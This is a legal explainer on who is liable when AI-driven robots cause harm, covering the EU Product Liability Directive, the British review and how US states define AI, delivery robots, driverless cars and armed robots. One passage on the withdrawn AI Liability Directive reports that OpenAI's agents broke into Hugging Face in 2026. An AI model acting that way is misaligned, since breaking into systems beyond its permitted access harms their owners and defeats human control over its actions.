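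The owner can also sue the software company, as the manufacturer of a defective component. Because that company is outside the EU, any importer or authorised representative it has in the EU is liable too. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if the owner cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the owner's request.

The robot maker and the software company are jointly and severally liable, so the owner can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. No contract can limit what they owe the owner, but the robot maker can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company. The software company has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions, for example because the robot maker gave it the wrong weight limits for the arm.

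Other events would lead to different results:

| What happened | Robot maker | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The authorised update made the robot unsafe | Liable | Liable |
| The supplier followed the robot maker's wrong specifications | Liable | Not liable, if it proves this |
| A hacker used a security flaw in the model that made the robot less safe than people may expect | Liable | Liable |
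| The owner negligently ignored a safety update that would have prevented the accident | Reduced liability or none | Reduced liability or none |
| The owner installed another company's model without the robot maker's consent | Probably not liable for defects in that model | The other company is liable, if it supplied the model commercially |

Under the Directive, the owner has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and under recital 40 an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. A robot bought in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it through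 an update in 2027. For machinery, safety law sets the threshold for a substantial modification, and that threshold fits retrained neural networks poorly.

### What the owner has to prove

The owner must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that either company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's ability to keep learning and any reasonably foreseeable use, including the way children behave. Warnings in the manual do not make an unsafe robot safe. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

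The companies hold most of the evidence. If the owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the records of each software version. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the companies to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which may mean compiling new documents.

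Several presumptions help the owner further, though the companies can rebut each of them:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- It presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Once there is an established defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect.
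- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and the owner shows that what is presumed is likely.

Swinging boiling water into a person is about as obvious a malfunction as the Directive's example of an exploding glass bottle, and burns are a typical result. The owner may therefore win without evidence about how the model works.

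The case is harder if the robot leaves the pan near the edge of the stove and a toddler pulls it down. A person might have left it there too, so the malfunction is not obvious. The owner would probably rely on the presumption for complex cases. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and does not require the claimant to explain the AI system's characteristics. The owner still has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps with video in which the robot always put pans at the back of the stove until the update. The companies could answer with the robot's recordings if these show that somebody else moved the pan.

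The presumption about safety requirements depends on definitions in safety law. Recital 46 applies it to a product that cannot record information about its operation when the law requires it to. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to record such information, which could help the owner here. But it would not help if the cooking robot counts as a household appliance with Wi-Fi, because radio law would then apply instead. The undefined terms "household appliance" and "self-evolving" could therefore affect who wins a compensation case, although neither term appears in the liability rules.

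The companies' best remaining defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, throughout the period when the manufacturer controlled the product. A company could argue that the failure appeared only in a combination of circumstances that no test would have included. The owner could answer that engineers have long known that neural networks can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that more testing in kitchens would have revealed the problem. The Directive does not settle whether general knowledge of this weakness is enough to defeat the defence.

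### Open-source software and information

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code on an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. Supply becomes commercial if the developer charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

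If university researchers publish a robot model in this way and a company builds it into the cooking robot, recital 15 makes the company liable for defects in the model but not the researchers. This is reasonable, because the company chose the model, profits from it and can test it. It also leaves the injured person with one fewer defendant, which matters if the robot company is bankrupt. Member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for such cases, but do not have to.

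The law is less clear for a business that gives its model away, because a free product can generally still reach the market in the course of a commercial activity. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian software developer, doubts that the exception covers a free tool that a company offers on its own website, because the business context probably outweighs the fact that the tool is free. A company that publishes an open model to attract customers to its paid cloud service would face the same question. The licence also matters, as it does under the AI Act, because a model whose licence bars some uses or users may not fit recital 14's description of open-source software.

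The line between software and information is harder to apply to systems that talk. An e-book that recommends mixing two dangerous cleaning products is information, so its publisher is not liable under the Directive. If the cooking robot's voice assistant gives the same advice and the robot's owner inhales the fumes, the manufacturer could argue that the Directive should treat both cases alike, because in each the harm comes from words that a person believed. The owner could reply that the assistant is software, that it generated the advice, and that the manufacturer decided how to train and test it. The owner's argument fits the Directive's definition of a product better, although recital 13 does not address generated text.

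### Where the new rules apply

Member states must bring national laws implementing the Directive into force by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

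Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Where a state is late, an injured person will have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. The wording may not allow courts to create a new presumption.

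Even states that are on schedule differ on some points. The law firm Covington's tracker, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), shows that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while the drafts or laws of nine other states keep it. The owner of the cooking robot would therefore have a stronger case in Finland than in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly allow this, so a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

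### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, in which the victim must show that someone acted wrongly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the proposal would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm. It covered only AI systems as the AI Act defines them, so victims would have had to show that the system met the inference test, which the Product Liability Directive does not require.

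The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it did not expect governments to agree. The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

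The withdrawal matters most for harm that the Product Liability Directive excludes. If the reception robot ranks job applicants and unfairly rejects one, the applicant has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. The applicant can still sue under national law, but the withdrawn proposal could have made the claim easier to prove.

Some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. In October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The Product Liability Directive already covers software that injures people at home, so that comparison is not a good argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak also asked for rules on harm during development and testing.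 The Directive leaves a real gap there, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

Stanciuc links the debate to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies cannot claim under it. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

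### Software as a product in the United States

In the United States, product liability comes mainly from state law, much of it made by judges. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts consult, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. The cooking robot is a product under this test, but the model that controls it is harder to classify, especially if the software company supplies it separately over the internet.

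In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed the claim about the app's design to proceed.

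In a suit over a teen's suicide, the judge held that the Character A.I. app is a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The complaint included both kinds of allegation. Its allegations about what the characters said about sex and suicide concern content, while its allegation that the app presents itself as a real person concerns design. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

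This reasoning could turn almost any harmful statement by a chatbot into a design claim, since the design produces every statement. Claimants' lawyers can therefore improve their chances by describing the same conversation as the result of a missing safeguard. There is also a good reason to treat chatbots differently from books, which cannot respond to a particular reader, because a developer can decide how its chatbot should respond when a child seems to be in danger. The US result for the voice assistant that gives dangerous cleaning advice would depend on whether the owner complained about the advice itself or about the lack of a check on it.

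*Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial court. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* notes that the claim only survived a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the order did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early victories may give claimants false hope, but also says the lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

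Other litigation is moving in the same direction as the Florida order. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) links the order to federal cases about social media addiction, in which the companies argued that their platforms were services, not products. It finds that courts are looking at what software does and how its makers designed it, and are extending this approach to AI systems.

*Garcia* also matters for suppliers. Google stayed in the case after the order, and *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses whether a developer can be liable as a component maker when another company builds its language model into a larger system. The software company in the robot case is in the same position. In the EU, Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive makes such a supplier liable if its component made the product defective. In the United States, a supplier may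 not know whether it is liable until a court rules, which is the drawback of the case-by-case approach that Casey and Lemley favour.

### The British review

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products supplied to consumers. The cooking robot fits that description more easily than a model a consumer downloads separately. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is considering whether to include software. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

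The Law Commission has published a consultation paper but not yet made final recommendations. Its *Product liability* summarises some of the provisional proposals. These would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, restart the time limit on claims after a producer substantially modifies a product, and extend that limit to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

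Northern Ireland must implement the new EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. An owner injured by a robot after an update may therefore have to meet different rules of proof in Belfast than in Liverpool.

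## How US states define artificial intelligence

People injured by robots rely mainly on state product liability law, which does not depend on a definition of AI. States have also passed laws about AI itself, which define it in four main ways. Some adapt the OECD's definition, which describes how software works. Others define AI by its use in decisions about people, by the type of output it produces, or by the amount of computation used to train it. As a result, a neural network that moves a robot arm is an AI system in Texas but falls outside the main AI laws of Colorado and Utah.

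### The OECD wording in Texas and California

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* created the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines an AI system as "any machine-based system that, for any explicit or implicit objective, infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

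This is close to the EU test but omits autonomy and adaptiveness. The omission changes little, because neither element excludes much in the EU. The more important differences are that TRAIGA has no equivalent of the EU's exclusions for simpler software and must be interpreted broadly. The warehouse arm that tunes its own PID controller and the arm that only plans its path are probably not AI systems in the EU, but they are more likely to qualify in Texas.

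As introduced, the Texas bill defined AI by technique, as "the use of machine learning and related technologies" that train statistical models on data. That definition would probably have excluded a robotic arm whose expert system applies rules from experienced packers, though the enacted definition arguably includes it.

A robot arm controlled by a neural network clearly meets the Texas definition because it changes a physical environment. Its maker nevertheless has almost no duties under TRAIGA, which mostly prohibits deliberate misconduct, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. TRAIGA also prohibits AI that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves or others, but this rule concerns software that influences people. It would not apply if a cleaning robot in a shopping centre accidentally ran into a bystander and broke their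 leg. TRAIGA does not require the maker to test the robot before selling it or to report the accident.

Two disclosure duties in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) can apply to robots. A city that puts a reception robot in its town hall must tell visitors they are dealing with AI, even if this is obvious. A hospital that treats a patient with an AI-driven surgical robot must tell the patient about the AI no later than the day treatment begins, except in an emergency. Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and only after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation.

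A 2024 California law, AB 2885, added the same definition of AI to several of the state's legal codes. It defines AI as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition includes autonomy but not adaptiveness, and it gives no examples of outputs. The word "engineered" could extend it to systems that are not machines.

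The common definition creates no duties by itself; each law that uses it adds its own. One such law, AB 316, would help the injured bystander. Under this law, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The robot's maker can still dispute that the robot caused the injury or that anyone could have foreseen it. The law applies to physical injuries, but only in a lawsuit, and it does not require the maker to do anything before the sale.

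### Decisions about people in Colorado and California

Colorado starts from the decision that software influences. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a technology has to pass four tests before the main duties apply:

1. It "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output".
2. Someone uses the output "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.
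3. The decision is consequential, which means that it concerns access, eligibility, selection, pay or important terms in education, employment, home sales and leases, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.
4. The output materially influences the decision. It must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome.

The first two tests define automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and a technology that passes all four is "covered ADMT". Its developer must tell the businesses that use it about its purpose, training data and limitations. Those businesses must notify people that they use it. After an unfavourable decision, they must also explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

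None of these tests requires inference, so a program that applies hand-written rules can qualify. Both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards could qualify in Colorado, although the manual one's status under the AI Act is uncertain. Colorado exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so a lender might avoid the law by keeping a simple scorecard in a spreadsheet that an employee interprets.

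If the reception robot ranks job applicants and an employer relies on the rankings, it passes all four tests. The cleaning robot that hits a bystander fails the third test, because avoiding a collision has nothing to do with a job, a loan or any other listed subject. It fails even though its camera images might contain personal data and a lawyer could argue that choosing whether to stop for someone is a decision about that person. The bystander can sue under product liability law, which the act expressly preserves, but the AI definition does not help their case.

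A warehouse robot that assigns tasks according to workers' past performance is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its status in Colorado is less clear. Colorado excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially influence matters such as selection or pay. The employer probably has duties there if the robot gives some workers better-paid tasks, but probably not if every task pays the same.

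The maker of a talking robot can use another exclusion, for technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language. It applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the technology for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. A customer that configures the reception robot to assess applicants loses the exclusion and, as under Article 25 of the AI Act, takes on the developer's role. A maker that did not intend, advertise or otherwise provide for this use is not liable for it under the state act's provisions on discrimination.

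California's privacy regulations, which businesses must comply with from the same day, also use the term ADMT. They define it as technology that processes personal information and uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business does not substantially replace a human if someone who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

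If a trained recruiter reads the robot's ranking, checks each application and sometimes disagrees, the ranking system is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under California's rules, but Colorado's rules cover it if the ranking affects who gets the job. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different and notes that California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy act. That act mainly covers businesses with high revenue or large amounts of personal data, while Colorado's definitions of developer and deployer have no size threshold. Neither state's rules cover collisions involving the robot.

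### How Colorado replaced "high-risk" AI

Colorado originally combined the OECD wording with a test based on a system's role in decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system in the words that Texas adopted a year later. A system was high-risk if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". Developers and users of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and most users also had to assess the systems' impact every year.

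Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but, as Workforce Bulletin reports, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They did not amend it over the following year. In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several members of Congress asked for a delay until January 2027, according to xAI's later complaint (2026). The legislature instead postponed the act to 30 June 2026.

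xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises its six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The company objected especially to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact but exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 24 April, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Three days later, the court paused enforcement.

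Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It repealed the 2024 act before any of its duties had applied, and dropped the terms "artificial intelligence system", "high-risk" and "algorithmic discrimination". The new definitions changed the scope in several ways:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A system that infers how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes outputs used in decisions about people |
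| Link to the decision | Assists in making it and could alter the outcome | Is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Employment | Any employment opportunity | One that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |
| Housing | Housing in general | Leasing or buying a home in Colorado |
| Legal services | Included | Not included |
| Calculators and databases | Excluded unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision | Excluded without that condition |

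Software that a legal aid office uses to choose its clients has therefore fallen out of scope, unless the office counts as an essential government service. Software that selects freelancers probably has too, though the earlier, broader wording on employment arguably covered freelancers. The exclusion of databases in the last row could create another gap. If a database automatically rejects every tenant with an old eviction record, its owner can now argue that the law excludes databases even when they are used to make decisions. The attorney general could reply that the whole screening system is more than a database.

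The change in how a system must be linked to a decision may matter most. Suppose a recruiter sees an applicant's low score but would have rejected the applicant anyway. The score could have altered the outcome, which was enough under the 2024 act. Under the 2026 act, the employer can argue that the score did not affect the outcome, and the applicant is unlikely to find out whether this is true.

The attorney general can address this problem by writing rules with presumptions and examples. The draft rules of August 2026 offered two standards, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower presumption of material influence that stays closer to the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A presumption makes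 sense because the employer has the records showing how it used the score. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on the meaning of "materially influence" are optional.

The new act is also more lenient toward sectors that have their own regulators. Holland & Knight (2026) lists accommodations for health care, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law now have few duties under the act outside employment decisions. The act's ADMT duties do not apply to medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, which excludes most surgical robots. The 2024 act already excluded systems that the agency had approved.

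The new act can cover decision software that does not infer anything, which the 2024 act excluded, so its definition is not simply narrower. Its duties are clearly lighter, though. Legislators removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Davis Polk, 2026).

Under the 2024 act, a company that offered any AI system meant to interact with consumers had to disclose that the system was AI, unless this was obvious. The duty did not depend on high-risk status, so it would have covered a robot that only gave directions. The 2026 act has no such duty. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a separate law on conversational AI services. That law requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are talking to AI, and its definitions determine whether it covers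 a talking robot.

The 2024 act would not have protected the bystander in the shopping centre either. Its definition of an AI system used the OECD wording, which includes effects on physical environments, so it covered the cleaning robot. But the duties to prevent harm applied only to high-risk systems, which had to influence a consequential decision.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the new act

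The court's April order also applies to the replacement act. Attorney General Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law during the lawsuit. The order shields violations that occur before then from enforcement as well. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make its request. If Weiser adopts them at the end of December, xAI can wait until late January, and the act could be in force for weeks or months before anyone can enforce it.

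Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the 2024 act against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also described the pause as general. xAI may have to amend its complaint, because much of it challenges a term that no longer exists.

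Law firms disagree about when Colorado's new AI act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay it, and Davis Polk says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules. The act sets 1 January 2027 without either condition, so businesses should prepare for that date even if the attorney general cannot act on violations immediately.

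### Type of output in Utah

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 covers generative AI. The definition, as amended in 2025, requires a system to be trained on data, be designed to simulate conversation with a consumer through text, audio or visual communication, and generate "non-scripted outputs similar to outputs created by a human" with little or no human oversight.

A business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose this if a consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk interactions.

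A model that outputs only movements is outside Utah's definition because it does not hold a conversation, even though its movements are unscripted and may look very human. The definition covers the reception robot's spoken answers if a language model generates them, but it does not cover the robot's steering. A robot that plays recorded phrases is also outside the definition, because its speech is scripted. Utah's approach suits a law against deceiving consumers, since people are more likely to think they are dealing with a human when they hear fluent speech than when they see a moving arm.

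Utah also bars businesses from blaming generative AI as a defense when they are accused of breaching consumer protection law. This would help a customer whom the reception robot misled about a price, but rarely someone it ran over, since a collision does not normally breach that law.

### Training compute in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, uses three nested definitions. An AI model must meet the state's common definition of AI. It is a foundation model if its developer trained it on a broad dataset, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other significant modifications. That threshold is ten times the one the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

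Developers of frontier models must publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents. Larger duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Today's open robot models fall far below this threshold. OpenVLA's total of about 9.6 × 10²² operations is roughly a thousandth of it. A company that adapts another firm's frontier model to control a robot becomes a frontier developer only if it uses enough compute itself to meet the threshold. Otherwise, the robot maker has no duties under SB 53, and the firm that trained the original model keeps its duties.

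Catastrophic risks under SB 53 involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a frontier developer must also report loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if there is only one victim. If a frontier model steers the cleaning robot into the bystander, its developer may have to report the accident to the state, usually within 15 days. It is unclear whether an ordinary mistake counts as "loss of control". The term fits a robot that ignores a command to stop better than one that fails to notice a person. If a smaller model made the same mistake, nobody would have to report it under SB 53.

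New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. It covered distilled models, which learn to imitate a frontier model, if their own compute cost more than $5 million. That could have included a model distilled to run on a robot's onboard computer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

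Companies can apply a compute threshold fairly easily because they can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to physical danger, since a robot arm running a model with a few million parameters can crush a hand and a frontier model that only writes text cannot. Legislators chose the threshold to identify the most capable models, so this is a problem only if someone relies on these laws to make robots safe.

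### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute had displaced these state definitions by early December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal legislative framework followed in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the Colorado case as part of this policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one requires an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation.

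The Justice Department intervened against state AI rules for the first time in the Colorado case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the 2024 act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. The department was objecting to what companies had to do, not to which software counted as AI. The replacement law leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law, so the department would need a different argument against it.

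Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Polis had signed the law that repealed and replaced it.

Federal action could affect the four methods differently. If Congress stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, the compute definitions in California and New York would be most at risk, because the laws that use them impose duties on developers. Definitions based on decisions would be safer, since those laws place most duties on employers, lenders and other businesses that use the software. They would still be at risk if Congress overrode every state law that mentions AI or automated decisions. Texas's broad definition may be safer because the state attached so few duties to it.

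The courts could also weaken the disclosure duties. xAI's complaint includes free speech claims. If the company directs them at the new Colorado act, the court may have to consider how far a state can go in requiring companies to describe their own software. A ruling against Colorado would encourage challenges to other states' disclosure rules, including Utah's. It would not affect general product liability law, which the injured bystander depends on.

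## How US states define delivery robots, armed robots and AI toys

Besides general AI laws, states have laws for particular kinds of machine, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and talking toys. Some of these laws permit machines that meet their definitions to do certain things. A delivery company wants its robot to meet the definition so that it can use the sidewalk, whereas a toy maker wants its talking bear to fall outside a definition that would ban it.

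### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Virginia's 2017 statute covered an electrically powered device "operated on sidewalks, shared-use paths, and crosswalks and intended primarily to transport property", according to *VA HB2016* (2017), reproduced by the legislation tracker LegiScan. The device had to weigh less than 50 pounds (23 kg) without cargo, have a maximum speed of 10 mph (16 km/h) and be able to run with or without a person controlling or monitoring it. The legislature raised the weight limit to 500 pounds (227 kg) in 2020, according to *SB758* (2020) from VPAP, a non-profit that tracks Virginia politics.

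The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) defines a personal delivery device as a ground device "manufactured for transporting cargo or goods" that weighs 550 pounds (249 kg) or less without cargo and has a driving system "that allows remote or autonomous operation, or both". It may travel at up to 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas and 25 mph (40 km/h) on roads. An empty device at Pennsylvania's weight and pedestrian-area speed limits has about sixteen times the kinetic energy of one at Virginia's 2017 limits.

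When Pennsylvania passed its delivery robot law, Washington's weight limit was 120 pounds (54 kg) and only Florida allowed higher sidewalk speeds, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. Accessibility advocates and the Teamsters union were among the Pennsylvania law's opponents.

A device that fits the definition counts as a pedestrian in Pennsylvania, as the newspaper's headline suggests. It needs no vehicle title or registration, but it must give way to people and cyclists. FindLaw's *Virginia Code Title 46.2. Motor Vehicles § 46.2-908.1:1* shows that Virginia gives devices a pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks and crosswalks, and requires operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. A robot outside the definition does not get this permission to use sidewalks and crosswalks, and this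 law does not require its operator to carry the insurance.

Pennsylvania's definition does not require autonomy, so a robot that a worker steers from an office can qualify. Virginia's 2017 definition did not cover such a robot unless it could also run without a person controlling or monitoring it. Neither definition mentions wheels. A 70-pound, four-legged robot that carries parcels on its back would have exceeded Virginia's original weight limit, but it falls within the 2020 limit. It would also be light enough for Pennsylvania, but the equipment rules in Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020) set a maximum length of 42 inches (107 cm), so it could not operate there if it were longer. The same rules require a braking system that can bring the device to a complete stop. A walking robot stops by placing its feet, so officials would have to decide whether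 legs count as brakes.

If the four-legged robot delivers lunches by day and patrols a car park at night, its status under Virginia's 2017 wording depends on which job is primary. Pennsylvania's definition has no "primarily", so a company could argue that a robot made for both jobs is still manufactured for transporting goods, while an inspector could answer that it is a security robot with a cargo box. The company's argument is weaker for a robot sold as general-purpose, because carrying goods is only one of its many uses.

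### Driverless cars and the SAE levels

Statutes on driverless cars start from the division of work between the car and the driver. Many borrow their terms from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels:

- At Level 0, the car only gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking.
- At Level 1, it steers or controls its speed.
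- At Level 2, it does both, but the driver must supervise all the time.
- At Level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over on request.
- At Level 4, it does all the driving in certain conditions and can bring itself to safety if something goes wrong.
- At Level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

Nevada's first definition of an autonomous car had included technology in luxury cars. The state's 2017 statute uses SAE's numbered levels and counts a car as autonomous only from Level 3, which excludes cars that keep their lane under the driver's supervision. Texas adopted SAE's concepts that year without the numbers. To count as an "automated driving system" in Texas, a system had to perform the entire "dynamic driving task", SAE's term for steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to it, and respond to its own failures without a person. That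 appears to exclude Level 3 cars, which rely on a person as the backup.

The SAE levels leave out several things that matter for safety. A Level 2 car can steer into a barrier, but these definitions do not cover it because the driver is supposed to prevent that. SAE also assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent, not by how well the car drives, so a manufacturer can keep a capable system at Level 2 by requiring supervision, much as an EU provider influences classification through the intended purpose.

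The levels also describe only driving on roads. A driverless van with a robot arm that puts parcels on doorsteps may be Level 4, but that rating does not cover whether the arm will hit a passer-by. Sidewalk robots fit the scheme poorly too. Pennsylvania's legislators placed their delivery device rules in a chapter called "Highly Automated Vehicles", although the state does not treat the devices as vehicles.

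### Armed robots

The best-known state proposal on armed robots is Massachusetts bill H.1978, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). It defines a robotic device as one that can move, navigate or fly while its operator or supervisor is some distance away, whether it acts on commands, sensor data or both. The definition expressly includes drones.

The 2023 version of the bill limited "robotic device" to machines that move on the ground. That version also covered drones, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that supported it, so the main change in the newer text is that "robotic device" includes them.

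A remote-controlled toy car is a robotic device under this definition. The breadth does little harm, because the bill would only ban manufacturing, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a device that is "equipped or mounted with a weapon". Because the ban includes modifying and possessing, it would cover a hobbyist who attaches a pepper spray canister to a consumer drone, even if the drone never flies. A first offence would carry up to five years in state prison. Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, supported the 2023 bill and pointed to makeshift efforts to arm general-purpose robots.

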